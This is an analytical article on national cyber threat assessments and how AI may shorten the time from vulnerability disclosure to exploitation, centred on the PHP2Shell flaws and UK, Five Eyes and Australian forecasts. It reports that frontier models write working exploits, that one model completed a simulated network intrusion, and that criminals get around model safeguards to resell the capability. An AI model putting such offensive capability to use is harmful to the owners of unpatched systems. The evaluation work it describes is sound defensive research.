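# How national cyber threat assessments project AI's effect on attack timelines, and the evidence behind them

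## What a cyber threat assessment is, and what "time to exploit" means

A national cyber threat assessment is a document in which a government's intelligence analysts judge who will attack the country's computer systems, by what means, and how that will change over the next few years. Some now deal only with artificial intelligence, and one of their main forecasts is that AI will leave defenders less time to fix flawed software before attackers exploit it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, that attackers now need only days to start using a flaw once it is public, and that AI will "almost certainly" shorten that time further.

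That claim is harder to check than it looks because time to exploit can be measured between different start and end points, AI could affect it in more than one way, and "almost certainly" is a technical term that stands for a percentage.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code or procedure that uses it. Disclosure is when the vulnerability becomes public, often together with its fix, called a patch. A vulnerability is a zero-day while no patch exists. It becomes an n-day once the vendor releases one, and attackers then have to find systems whose owners have not installed it.

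### The life of one vulnerability

Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, went through the whole cycle in 2026. Researchers nicknamed the pair PHP2Shell. Both let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains the main mechanism: when PHP runs out of memory halfway through a request, it abandons the data it was building and jumps to its clean-up code, which treats the half-built data as complete. An attacker can exploit that mistake with a carefully built web request and take control of the server.

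The flaws date back to PHP 5.4, so they are more than a decade old. In 2024, a developer working through the findings of an outside audit noticed signs of the memory problem, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026). Nobody had a concrete way to attack it, every proposed fix had drawbacks, and the work stalled. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working route to remote code execution from the same root cause, and OpenAI independently pointed to that cause the same day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported another route on 24 August.

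After receiving the report, the maintainers spent about ten weeks preparing a patch in private. They planned to release it on 22 October, but the flaws' identifiers leaked onto a forum on 20 October, so they moved the release up to 14:00 UTC on the 21st. The patch and the disclosure came out together, as is usual when researchers and vendors coordinate.

Amazon's network of decoy servers, MadPot, recorded an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before the patch. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026) adds that Amazon does not know how the attacker got information about the vulnerability. Mass exploitation followed almost immediately after the announcement. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before disclosure, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after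 it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and then millions.

Patching by users is the last step and takes the longest. *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (Cybernews, 2026) includes a count by the scanning company Censys, which found more than half of the roughly 50 million exposed servers still unpatched about a month after the release. Many owners had no easy update to install because 73% of PHP installations were on unsupported versions, according to Tom's Hardware. Workarounds helped only a little. PHP's advisory, in its *News Archive* (2026), lists several settings that reduce exposure but describes an update as the only complete solution.

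### Starting and stopping the clock

Time to exploit is the time from a vulnerability's disclosure, or from the release of its patch, to its first known use in an attack. It is negative when the attack came first. For PHP2Shell, it could be almost anything from minus four days to plus nine, depending on what counts as an attack.

| What stops the clock | Date in 2026 | Time to exploit, counted from the patch |
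| --- | --- | --- |
| First attempt against Amazon's decoys | 17 October | −4 days |
| Attempts by several attackers against the same decoys | 21 October, from about 02:00 GMT | −12 hours |
| Entry in the US known-exploited list | 27 October | 6 days |
| Earliest campaign against Check Point's gateways | 30 October | 9 days |

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the known-exploited list, a catalogue of vulnerabilities confirmed to have been used in attacks. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reports that CISA added both flaws in the week after the patch, without naming a victim. The 30 October date comes from the security company Check Point. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that attackers in those campaigns succeeded in planting backdoors and destructive tools.

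A time to exploit depends on whether it is measured to the first attempt or the first successful attack, and the two can be hard to tell apart. Amazon could not tell whether the early attempts would have worked on real systems. ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update* reports that the security firm Sophos announced a successful breach at a customer, then withdrew the finding on 22 October because it had found only scanning and failed attempts. Early reports can also miss successful attacks. Jamieson O'Reilly, who founded the security company Dvuln, told Information Age that confirmed compromises usually surface weeks or months later. Any time to exploit is therefore provisional, especially for a recent vulnerability.

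The start is easier to define, though it also varies. The NCSC counted from the release of security updates in its January 2024 assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, and from disclosure in 2025. The two usually fall on the same day, but if a vendor takes three months to fix a publicly known flaw, they are three months apart. Even with PHP2Shell, the start was not exact. The software distributor Chainguard shipped the repaired version more than six hours early, and anyone who compared it with the old code could begin working out what the flaw was.

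The patch window is the time a particular defender has to apply a fix before attackers use the flaw against them, so it varies from one defender to the next. One attempt against a decoy on 17 October makes the time to exploit negative, but it did not affect millions of other servers, whose owners could still patch in time. A figure based on the first attack anywhere therefore overstates the urgency for a typical defender. For PHP2Shell the overstatement was small, given what Cloudflare saw in the first two hours.

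### What AI could speed up

People often conflate the claim that AI finds more flaws with the claim that AI turns known flaws into attacks faster. For example, *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's cyber agency, the NCSC, moves within two sentences from AI's skill at discovering vulnerabilities to attackers exploiting systems at greater speed and scale. Both claims may well be true, but they affect defenders differently.

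Faster discovery shortens the time between a flaw's introduction and its detection. If an attacker finds the flaw first, it is a zero-day and there is no patch window, while a researcher's discovery leads to another patch that administrators must install before attackers exploit the flaw. @IT reports that the PHP maintainers published 15 vulnerabilities from July 2026 onwards while sorting through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, and that they patched another 18 flaws on 19 November. An administrator facing that many updates is worse off even if attackers take as long to exploit each flaw as they did before.

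Faster exploitation of known flaws shortens the time between disclosure and attack. In that time, an attacker has to read the patch or advisory, work out the flaw, write a reliable exploit, and find machines to use it on. AI could help at every step. NCSC's reasoning in 2024 concerned only the last step, where it expected faster and more precise reconnaissance, the search for vulnerable devices. The PHP case offers some evidence on exploit writing. Wiz's researchers used Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find the flaws and to turn complicated memory errors into working exploits, which would otherwise have taken a lot of manual testing, according to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026). The researchers were defenders working before disclosure, but attackers need the same skill afterwards. It is unknown whether the attacker of 17 October had such help.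 Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* (2026) reports that no evidence connects AI to that attempt.

Confusing the two claims also makes the statistics easy to misread. If AI only helped attackers find more zero-days, the average time to exploit would fall, perhaps below zero, because more of the attacks in the sample would have come before the patch. Attackers would still need as long as before to turn a published patch into an exploit. A falling average alone is therefore weak evidence that AI has sped up attacks on known flaws.

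AI can also help defenders shorten the time from report to patch and from patch to installation. Wiz used it to test PHP's fixes, and NCSC expects it to help system owners and developers. If patching sped up as much as exploitation did, the patch window would not shrink. But some servers still run unsupported PHP, which is a reason to doubt that patching will speed up everywhere.

### Who writes the assessments

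The British assessments come from NCSC Assessment, a unit that combines classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources. It follows standards set by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post created in 2005 within the Joint Intelligence Organisation. The PHIA leads a profession of more than 1,700 government analysts. The standards require analysts to explain their probability language and to state how their key judgements agree with or differ from earlier published ones. The second requirement is useful for following the AI series, which has editions from January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026. The latest, NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), makes projections up to 2028.

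When the minister Pat McFadden launched the 2025 edition, he said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", Tech Monitor reported. The public version contains mostly conclusions. NCSC cited no dataset, incident or study for its claim that the interval had shrunk to days. The classified part may contain excellent evidence, but outsiders can't check it and have to test the claim against public records.

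Government agencies also publish alerts and guidance, which carry different weight from assessments. Agencies issue alerts to prompt immediate action on a particular danger. On 21 October 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate told organisations to monitor their PHP applications and prepare to patch. Its message, reproduced in iTnews' *Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken* (2026), contains no forecast. Guidance is standing advice on good practice, such as NCSC's guidelines for building AI systems securely.

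Speeches are harder to interpret because officials mix assessed judgements with their own phrasing. In June 2026 the head of NCSC relayed an assessed judgement that attackers will "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known vulnerabilities in legacy technology at scale (RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* has the text). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*, he spoke in November of "a real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents, but "real prospect" has no defined meaning.

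Paraphrasing also loses precision. The 2025 assessment states that AI tools will "almost certainly" improve attackers' ability to exploit known vulnerabilities by 2027. The NCSC's press release says the tools "are set to" do so, and Tech Monitor's report says they "will likely" do so. On the official scale, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95%, while "likely" means 55% to 75%.

### The probability yardstick

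The scale exists because ordinary probability words mean different things to different people. *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay by the CIA's Sherman Kent, gives the classic example. In March 1951, American analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility" without giving a number. Britain's Defence Intelligence developed a common yardstick in the early 2000s, and analysts across the government now use an updated form, which PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out.

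| Term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | about 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | about 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | about 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

The gaps between the ranges are deliberate because, according to Defence Intelligence (2023), a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. As a result, British analysts have no term for even odds, whereas the American standard, *ICD 203*, includes "roughly even chance".

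An analyst who writes "almost certainly" about twenty separate events should expect at most one of them not to happen. With "highly likely", it is normal for one or two events in ten not to happen. "Realistic possibility" is the easiest term to misread, because it sounds like a warning but means that the event will probably not happen. NCSC used it in 2025 for critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, and only if defences lag or stay as they are. "Unlikely" means a chance of between one in four and about one in three. NCSC used it for fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027, so a single such attack would not show that the analysts had judged badly.

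PHIA also has a separate rating of high, moderate or low confidence for how sound the basis of a judgement is. NCSC did not rate its judgements this way in the 2024 and 2025 editions, so a reader cannot tell whether an "almost certainly" rests on plenty of data or on a strong argument and very little data.

"AI will almost certainly reduce this further" means there is at least a 95% chance that AI will cause some reduction, but the percentage doesn't cover the size of that reduction either. A fall from five days to four would satisfy the statement, and so would a fall from five days to an hour.

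## The British projections, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024, in the first of its three assessments of AI, NCSC expected AI to help attackers over the next two years mainly with social engineering, such as writing more convincing phishing emails. By May 2025, NCSC was more concerned about software flaws and had raised its judgement on exploit timing from "highly likely" to "almost certainly". The November 2026 assessment covers current trends and projections to 2028.

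The 2024 and 2025 editions cover much of the same ground, which makes them easy to compare.

| Subject | January 2024 | May 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General assumption | No significant breakthrough in transformative AI | None, but "technical surprise is likely" |
| Time to exploit | Already falling; AI highly likely to make the problem worse | Down to days; AI almost certain to cut it further |
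| Where AI helps attackers most | Social engineering | Highly likely vulnerability research and exploit development |
| Zero-days | No judgement, except that a breakthrough could matter | AI highly likely to help the most skilled attackers find and exploit them |
| Full automation | No judgement | Unlikely for advanced, end-to-end attacks |
| Advanced uses of AI | Highly likely only for attackers with good data, expertise and money | Full potential open only to highly capable states |
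| Spread to other attackers | Almost certain, through criminal and commercial markets | Highly likely, to a wider range of states and other groups |
| Defence | AI will offset some of the threat, by an unknown amount | Almost certain divide between systems that keep pace and those that don't |

NCSC's view of how attackers would use AI changed less. In both editions, NCSC expected them to improve their existing techniques rather than acquire new ones. Richard Horne, its chief executive, still held that view in a November 2026 speech reported by Infosecurity Magazine. He said AI had not "invented new ways to attack us" but let attackers find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities on a much larger scale.

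### Conditions and end dates

The 2024 judgements assume no "significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the period. NCSC defined transformative AI as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, and gave artificial general intelligence as an example. It warned that a breakthrough could greatly affect malware and zero-day exploits, and that readers should keep the assumption under review. But it didn't explain what would count as significant. A model that wrote excellent exploits but otherwise changed society little might not qualify, even though it would undermine several of the judgements.

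In 2025 the NCSC dropped the assumption and wrote that "technical surprise is likely", which on the official scale means a probability of 55% to 75%. It's unclear whether its other probabilities allow for such a surprise, as they should. The analysts may have estimated them assuming no surprises and added the warning as a caveat. If so, the judgement that fully automated attacks were unlikely deserves less weight.

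The 2025 edition also attaches a narrower condition to one judgement. NCSC saw a realistic possibility (40% to just under 50%) that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, "assuming a lag, or no change to cyber security mitigations". It did not attach this condition to its judgement on exploit timing. The overall probability that critical systems become more vulnerable depends partly on how likely the condition is, and NCSC gave no figure for that. It saw at most a 5% chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, so some organisations will very probably fall behind, though these may not be the ones that run critical systems.

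The end dates are vague too. Some of the 2024 judgements cover "the next two years", which would end in January 2026, while others run "to 2025" and one covers eighteen months. NCSC thought more advanced uses of AI were unlikely "before 2025", which was eleven months away. In the next edition, "to 2027" could mean 20 months or 32, depending on whether it includes 2027 itself. It probably does, judging by how the agency later described its forecasts to 2028. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), a November press release, puts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure "within two years" in its headline.

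### Exploit timing

In 2024 the NCSC wrote that the time between the release of security updates and the exploitation of unpatched software was "already reducing", which made patching harder for network managers. It judged that AI was "highly likely to accelerate this challenge" because attackers would find vulnerable devices more quickly and precisely. Taken literally, this judgement is about how hard network managers' work would become, although the natural reading is that AI would shorten the time to exploit. The judgement could come true if more attackers looked for unpatched machines, even if none of them started any sooner.

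The 2025 assessment was much more direct. It said the time from disclosure to exploitation had "shrunk to days" and that AI would "almost certainly reduce this further". The probability rose from 80–90% to at least 95%, and the assessment now gave a rough starting level (days) as well as the direction of change.

The reasoning behind the judgement had also broadened by 2025. In 2024 the NCSC mentioned only reconnaissance, the search for vulnerable devices. In 2025 it made the judgement in a passage about vulnerability research and exploit development, straight after stating that AI tools will almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities.

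An attacker might need four days to understand a patch and write an exploit, and one day to find targets. If AI halved only the search for targets, the total would fall from five days to four and a half, compared with two and a half if it halved everything. The broader reasoning therefore allows for a much larger reduction. It also makes the forecast more likely to come true, since help with any one step would be enough. That alone could justify some of the extra confidence, even without new evidence that AI had become better at reconnaissance.

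NCSC expected the shorter interval to lead attackers to target more systems with missing updates. It also thought the change was "highly likely" to increase the threat to critical national infrastructure and its suppliers. It was particularly worried about poorly secured operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power lines.

According to the British projections, AI is highly likely to improve the discovery and exploitation of zero-days, but only for skilled attackers who can fine-tune a model (train an existing one further for a particular task) or build their own. The forecast for known vulnerabilities has a higher probability and is not limited to these attackers. This distinction is sensible because a published patch gives an attacker a strong hint about where the flaw is, whereas someone looking for a zero-day has to start without one.

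The timing judgement is weakest in attributing the shorter interval to AI. NCSC reported that the interval was already shrinking in January 2024, when it expected AI to give only limited help with exploit development. If whatever caused that decline continued, the interval would keep falling to 2027 with or without AI. The forecast that AI will reduce the interval means it will be shorter than if attackers didn't have AI, but NCSC didn't estimate how fast it would shrink without AI. A further fall would therefore be consistent with the forecast without confirming it.

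### Automation

The 2024 edition has no judgement on fully automated attacks. NCSC discussed automation only when writing about data, which it saw as the main barrier to scaling up automated reconnaissance, social engineering and malware.

In 2025 the analysts judged that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely in the period to 2027 (a 25% to 35% probability) and that skilled people would have to stay involved. That forecast doesn't cover a simple attack that an AI system carries out from start to finish, or an advanced one in which a person chooses the target and approves a few key steps.

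The NCSC was much more confident about partial automation. It said skilled attackers would "almost certainly" keep experimenting with automating parts of an attack, including finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and changing malware quickly to avoid detection. It also said it was "highly likely" that by 2027 they would be using AI-enabled automation to evade defences and work at a larger scale.

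NCSC's judgement that full automation is unlikely is compatible with its judgement that AI will shorten the time to exploit. An attacker could get an exploit from a model in an hour, check it by hand and then pick the victims. A person would be involved throughout, but the time to exploit would still be much shorter than before. The "unlikely" judgement is therefore no reason to expect that defenders will have as long to patch as they did in the past.

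Ben Dewar-Powell, head of information security at the government's AI Security Institute, told an industry event in October 2025 that his concern was "the automation of the entire kill chain", meaning every stage an attacker has to complete. He said campaigns that took weeks could take hours and run in parallel, according to The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’*. This is a larger change than the human-machine teamwork that NCSC expected up to 2027, but it doesn't contradict NCSC's forecast because he gave no date or probability.

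### Who gains

In 2024 NCSC divided attackers into three groups and estimated how much AI would help each of them over two years.

| Activity | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Novice criminals, hackers-for-hire, hacktivists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
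| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Moving through a network after a break-in | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC's scale rises from "minimal" to "moderate" to "uplift" to "significant", so "uplift" alone means more than "moderate uplift". One entry, for highly capable states in malware and exploits, gives a probability instead of an amount on this scale.

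That row is the most relevant to time to exploit, but it's hard to reconcile with the accompanying text. NCSC wrote that malware and exploit development would continue to rely on human expertise, and that any limited uplift would highly likely go only to attackers who were already capable. Yet in the table, novices gain more than organised criminals. The analysts may have meant that AI would help novices write basic tools they couldn't write before, while serious exploit work would still require experts. If so, readers can learn little from the table about who would exploit new vulnerabilities faster.

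NCSC expected so little in this area mainly because it thought AI could produce malware that evades existing security filters only if someone trained it on good exploit data. It saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states had stored enough malware to train such a model. This argument works best for attackers who train their own models, because those who use a large company's model have much less need for a private collection of exploits. NCSC partly anticipated this, since it saw a realistic possibility that data, expertise and money would matter less as better models spread.

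In the 2025 edition, NCSC still expected only highly capable states with money, training data and expertise to realise AI's full potential in advanced operations. It now expected almost everyone else to use or adapt commercial and open-source models. It also expected skilled criminals to find ways around the safeguards on available models and commercial security-testing tools, then sell the result as a service to less skilled customers. NCSC didn't estimate how long this would take, so readers can't tell how soon after a frontier model becomes able to write exploits an ordinary criminal could buy the same ability.

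In 2024 the NCSC thought it almost certain that criminal and commercial markets would make improved capability available to criminals and states. Its equivalent judgement in 2025 was only "highly likely". The lower probability doesn't show that the analysts had become less worried, because the 2025 claim is stronger: it concerns AI-enabled intrusion capability reaching a wider range of attackers.

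The NCSC became more pessimistic about defenders. In 2024 it wrote that defensive AI would offset the threat, although it needed more work to know by how much. In 2025 it expected a divide, with a large proportion of systems left more vulnerable. At the October 2025 event, Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, said he feared that AI would reveal more vulnerabilities than organisations could sort through and fix, and that those unable to use AI for defence would suffer "quite a painful correction". He also thought the country would end up in "a far better situation". He was concerned about the number of flaws rather than the speed of attacks on each one. The agency raised the same concern in May 2026, warning of a coming "patch wave" of urgent updates, according to the OECD's summary, *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026).

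### The judgements to 2028

Horne looked ahead to 2028 in a lecture on 17 June 2026 at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. NCSC published the assessment with the same end date five months later. Press reports differ on whether Horne called AI-enabled attacks on legacy technology "likely" or "highly likely".

ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes him as citing "our latest assessment" and saying it was "highly likely" that attackers would use AI against known flaws in the legacy technology behind critical national infrastructure by 2028. The phrase "highly likely" also appears in The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns*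 (2026).

RUSI's summary of the lecture has the weaker wording, "will likely be used". The same sentence appears in Security on Screen's *NCSC CEO* (2026), and a close variant in Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026), so all three may have worked from one press release. These versions also describe exploitation "at scale", which the sentence quoted by ITPro does not, so they give a lower probability for a bigger event. Computer Weekly also misreports Horne's figure, which was more than 200 incidents in the *year* to May, about three-quarters of them linked to states.

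NCSC's Annual Review 2026, which Horne launched on 3 November, made further forecasts. The table below combines them with the judgement from his lecture. It isn't a full list of what NCSC expects by 2028, so the analysts haven't necessarily dropped a subject that is missing from it.

| Judgement | Term | Probability | End date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers use AI against known vulnerabilities in legacy technology in critical infrastructure | Highly likely | 80–90% | 2028 |
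| AI-powered malware features in a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure | Highly likely | 80–90% | 2028 |
| Russia and China use AI routinely in cyber operations | "Likely" or "highly likely", depending on the report | 55–75% or 80–90% | 2028 |
| AI increases the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors | Highly likely | 80–90% | None given |
| AI fundamentally changes hostile actors' goals | Unlikely | 25–35% | None given |

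The legacy judgement could prove correct even if the time to exploit for new vulnerabilities didn't change. Legacy technology is old equipment and software, much of which no longer receives fixes from its maker. When no patch is coming, defenders can't protect a system by patching faster, and an attacker can use a ten-year-old flaw this year or next. AI would still help attackers by reducing the effort needed to find and attack such systems.

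Horne's forecast would also be easy to fulfil, because he spoke of attackers using AI *against* these vulnerabilities, and a failed attempt would arguably count. Its probability is much higher than that of the 2025 judgement that critical systems might become more vulnerable, which was just under 50% at most and conditional on defences lagging, but this difference in what would count makes the two hard to compare. The clearest change is that NCSC was now forecasting what attackers would do and had dropped the condition about defences.

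The ransomware judgement has changed more since 2024. NCSC then thought AI would "likely" contribute to the global ransomware threat, mostly by improving phishing and other ways of getting in, and expected organised criminals to gain very little in malware and exploits. It now considers AI-powered malware highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on British infrastructure, which includes energy, transport, food, healthcare and finance, according to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*.

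The size of the departure depends on what "AI-powered malware" means. The term could cover malware that consults a model while it runs and adapts to what it finds, which would be a serious development. It could also cover ordinary ransomware whose author had a chatbot write some of the code. The NCSC reported in January 2024 that ransomware groups were already using AI for coding, so in the second sense the AI part of the forecast is close to a given. The main uncertainties would then be whether criminals attack critical infrastructure with ransomware by 2028 and whether investigators can tell that AI was involved.

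Eastern Eye describes routine use of AI by Russia and China as "likely" in its summary and "highly likely" in the body of the article. Fakti.bg's Bulgarian report, *Прогнозират AI атаки срещу критичната инфраструктура на Острова до 2028 г*, uses the equivalent of "likely". Neither outlet quotes NCSC's sentence, but both wordings mean that NCSC thinks routine use is more likely than not.

The last two judgements come from the summary of NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the Annual Review. If "unlikely" has its official meaning there, the analysts see at least a one in four chance that AI will fundamentally change what hostile actors are trying to achieve. It would be surprising to mention a chance that high only in a subordinate clause, so the word probably has its everyday meaning. The "highly likely" in the same sentence may not have its official meaning either.

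News coverage of the Annual Review was again imprecise about the probabilities. ABC News' headline, *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), makes a flat prediction, while Euronews' *UK likely to face AI-powered cyberattacks by 2028, cyber chief warns* (2026) uses the weaker term "likely". Like ABC's, the headline of NCSC's own press release gives no probability.

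A forecast that something will happen "by 2028" sets a deadline, so an attack the week after publication would fulfil it. Some people in the security industry thought the forecasts were too relaxed. Anthony Young, chief executive of the security company Bridewell, told Infosecurity Magazine that a two-year warning "feels generous" because attackers already use AI. The objection has some force as a comment on how people read such dates, since a manager who sees "2028" may well plan for 2028.

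### The evidence NCSC gives

Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 edition cites a dataset, incident or outside study for any of its judgements, including those on exploit timing, and both link only to NCSC's own publications. Readers can't tell which judgements rest on classified intelligence and which on open sources.

NCSC's claim about exploit timing leaves out nearly everything needed to check it. "Days" could be an average or a median, and it could cover every vulnerability that attackers are known to have exploited or only the serious ones. NCSC also didn't specify which event marks the end of the interval. The professional standards require an explanation of how judgements differ from earlier ones, but the 2025 edition states only that it "builds on" the 2024 edition. It doesn't explain why exploit development replaced social engineering as the main concern within sixteen months.

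In the 2024 edition, NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of cyber operations "will indicate" that attackers had managed to harness AI. These increases are a poor indicator, because they could have other causes, such as a war or a growing ransomware market.

NCSC's incident counts from 2026 don't measure how many attackers used AI or how quickly they exploited a flaw, and the published figures seem inconsistent. In April, Horne said that the agency was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, a rate that had been fairly steady since the previous October, but that most were now traceable to hostile governments, as reported in The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). At that rate, there would have been more than 100 such incidents between October and April. Yet ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many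 organizations already had’* (2026) gives the Annual Review's total for September 2025 to August 2026 as only 80, out of 337 incidents that needed the agency's support. NCSC may have changed its definition, or one of the reports may be wrong.

According to the same ITPro article, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: exploitation of public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or exploitation of remote services. Faster exploitation of new flaws would mostly affect attacks on applications and remote services, and would hardly affect phishing or misuse of valid accounts. Because the 88% combines all four, it doesn't show what share of incidents a shorter time to exploit could affect.

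Horne's speeches give a better idea of what persuaded the agency. Daily Maverick (2026) reported that in April 2026 he said he expected AI to accelerate attacks by helping attackers identify vulnerabilities faster. In the June lecture he introduced the legacy judgement by saying that recent frontier models had "demonstrated their effectiveness at finding inherent vulnerabilities". By December the NCSC had published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

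Evidence that models can find flaws supports the legacy judgement only indirectly, because that judgement is about vulnerabilities that are already known. To support it directly, NCSC would need evidence that models can turn a published flaw into a working attack on old industrial equipment, and that attackers have access to those models. It may well have both, but Horne's argument as quoted goes straight from finding flaws to exploiting them.

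Horne's main example in November was PHP2Shell, which he called the best recent illustration of the danger of neglected technology. He said the NCSC had sent British organisations 110,000 notifications and alerts about it. The case supports his point about neglect, but it is weak evidence about attackers' use of AI, because the only people known to have used AI in it were the researchers who reported the flaws.

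## What the Five Eyes and other national agencies project

Five days after his RUSI lecture, Richard Horne signed a joint warning about AI with the heads of the cyber agencies of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These countries and Britain form the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), published on 22 June, is three pages of mostly advice to company leaders. Newspapers mostly quoted the line "The timeline is not years, it is months."

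### What "months" refers to

Just before this line, the agencies said they expected frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "Months" therefore describes when AI's capabilities will change, although it's unclear whether the agencies meant the start or the end of that change. Near the end of the statement, they used the same contrast to make a different point, that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months. They didn't predict a particular kind of attack in either place.

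The agencies wrote that AI is shortening the time between a vulnerability's discovery and its exploitation "ever more quickly". They gave no starting figure, rate, probability or data. They probably meant the time from disclosure, because they advise patching faster in response, which only helps once a patch exists. Discovery can come long before disclosure. The PHP maintainers, for example, had known about PHP2Shell for about ten weeks when they released the patch.

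Several news reports turned the statement into a warning that dangerous models or threats were months away. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reported that models capable of wreaking havoc were "months away" from being publicly available, but the quoted phrase isn't in the statement, and the agencies didn't discuss public availability. USSC's *AI models capable of devastating attacks on governments and business months away*, an Australian research centre's notice about a Guardian story, reported that models capable of "devastating new cyber attacks" would arrive in "mere months". The agencies never used the word "devastating". The Next Web's *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away* described the threats themselves as months away. Global News' *Five Eyes issue ‘call to action’ as AI becomes a ‘core’ cybersecurity* (2026) stayed closer to the statement, which the agencies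 themselves called a call to action.

The countdown also fits badly with the rest of the statement, where the agencies wrote that AI "is already here" and that adversaries already use it to move faster. Eleven weeks before the statement, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws and write working exploits for them. The journalists may have assumed that "months" meant the time until anyone could get such a model. The agencies didn't write that, but it's a reasonable guess, and CyberScoop put open-source models about six to eight months behind the leading companies.

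### Patch every day

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) published its first advice on 9 April, two days after Anthropic's announcement. It told organisations to adopt a "patch every day" mentality, to reduce testing before updates if the risk allowed, and to consider applying every patch whatever its severity rating. Attackers can chain several minor flaws into a serious attack, and those who assign ratings may not keep up with the number of new flaws.

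ASD recommended daily patching mainly because it expected vendors to use AI to find and fix more flaws, and so to release more patches. Ollie Whitehouse raised the same problem of volume in Britain. Attackers' use of AI was a secondary reason, which would make the advice more important once such capabilities spread. The advice would therefore make sense even if attackers exploited flaws no faster than before.

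By 30 April, ASD also had results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had tested Mythos. AISI found that Mythos was the first model to chain individual tasks into a complete intrusion, though it was not dramatically better than earlier models at the tasks themselves. On some runs it finished a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Its performance kept improving as the testers let it use more computing power, and ASD concluded that attackers' ability would increasingly depend on how much computing power and time they had. ASD acknowledged that the simulated networks had no active defenders or alerting, and that the model often got stuck where the network was divided into separate zones.

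ASD also cited Mozilla, which used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities and fixed them in a single Firefox release. Mozilla stressed that none belonged to a new class of flaw. ASD took this as support for its view that AI mainly accelerates discovery and exploitation and "does not introduce novel tactics or techniques". The result is good evidence about discovery, but it doesn't show how quickly anyone could have turned the flaws into attacks.

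In its April update, ASD wrote that it is "no longer safe" to assume that hostile actors will lag many months behind the frontier, because researchers had reproduced many of Mythos's discovery techniques with cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. ASD added a second reason in an update that Digital Policy Alert's *Cyber Security Centre's inquiry into frontier models and impact on cyber security* (2026) dates to 13 July. ASD reported that mid-tier models can achieve results comparable with the best ones when they have a good harness, which is the software around a model that plans its work, gives it tools and checks its output. If so, an attacker may not have to wait for a downloadable equivalent of Mythos.

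New Zealand was more cautious at first. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), published on 23 April, relied on Anthropic's report and attributed the claims about Mythos to the company. The agency wrote that other frontier models could also find vulnerabilities, but that making a working exploit with them "is not an automated process" and that their safeguards could make it harder. It asked senior leaders to consider how their organisations would manage if they had to patch more often.

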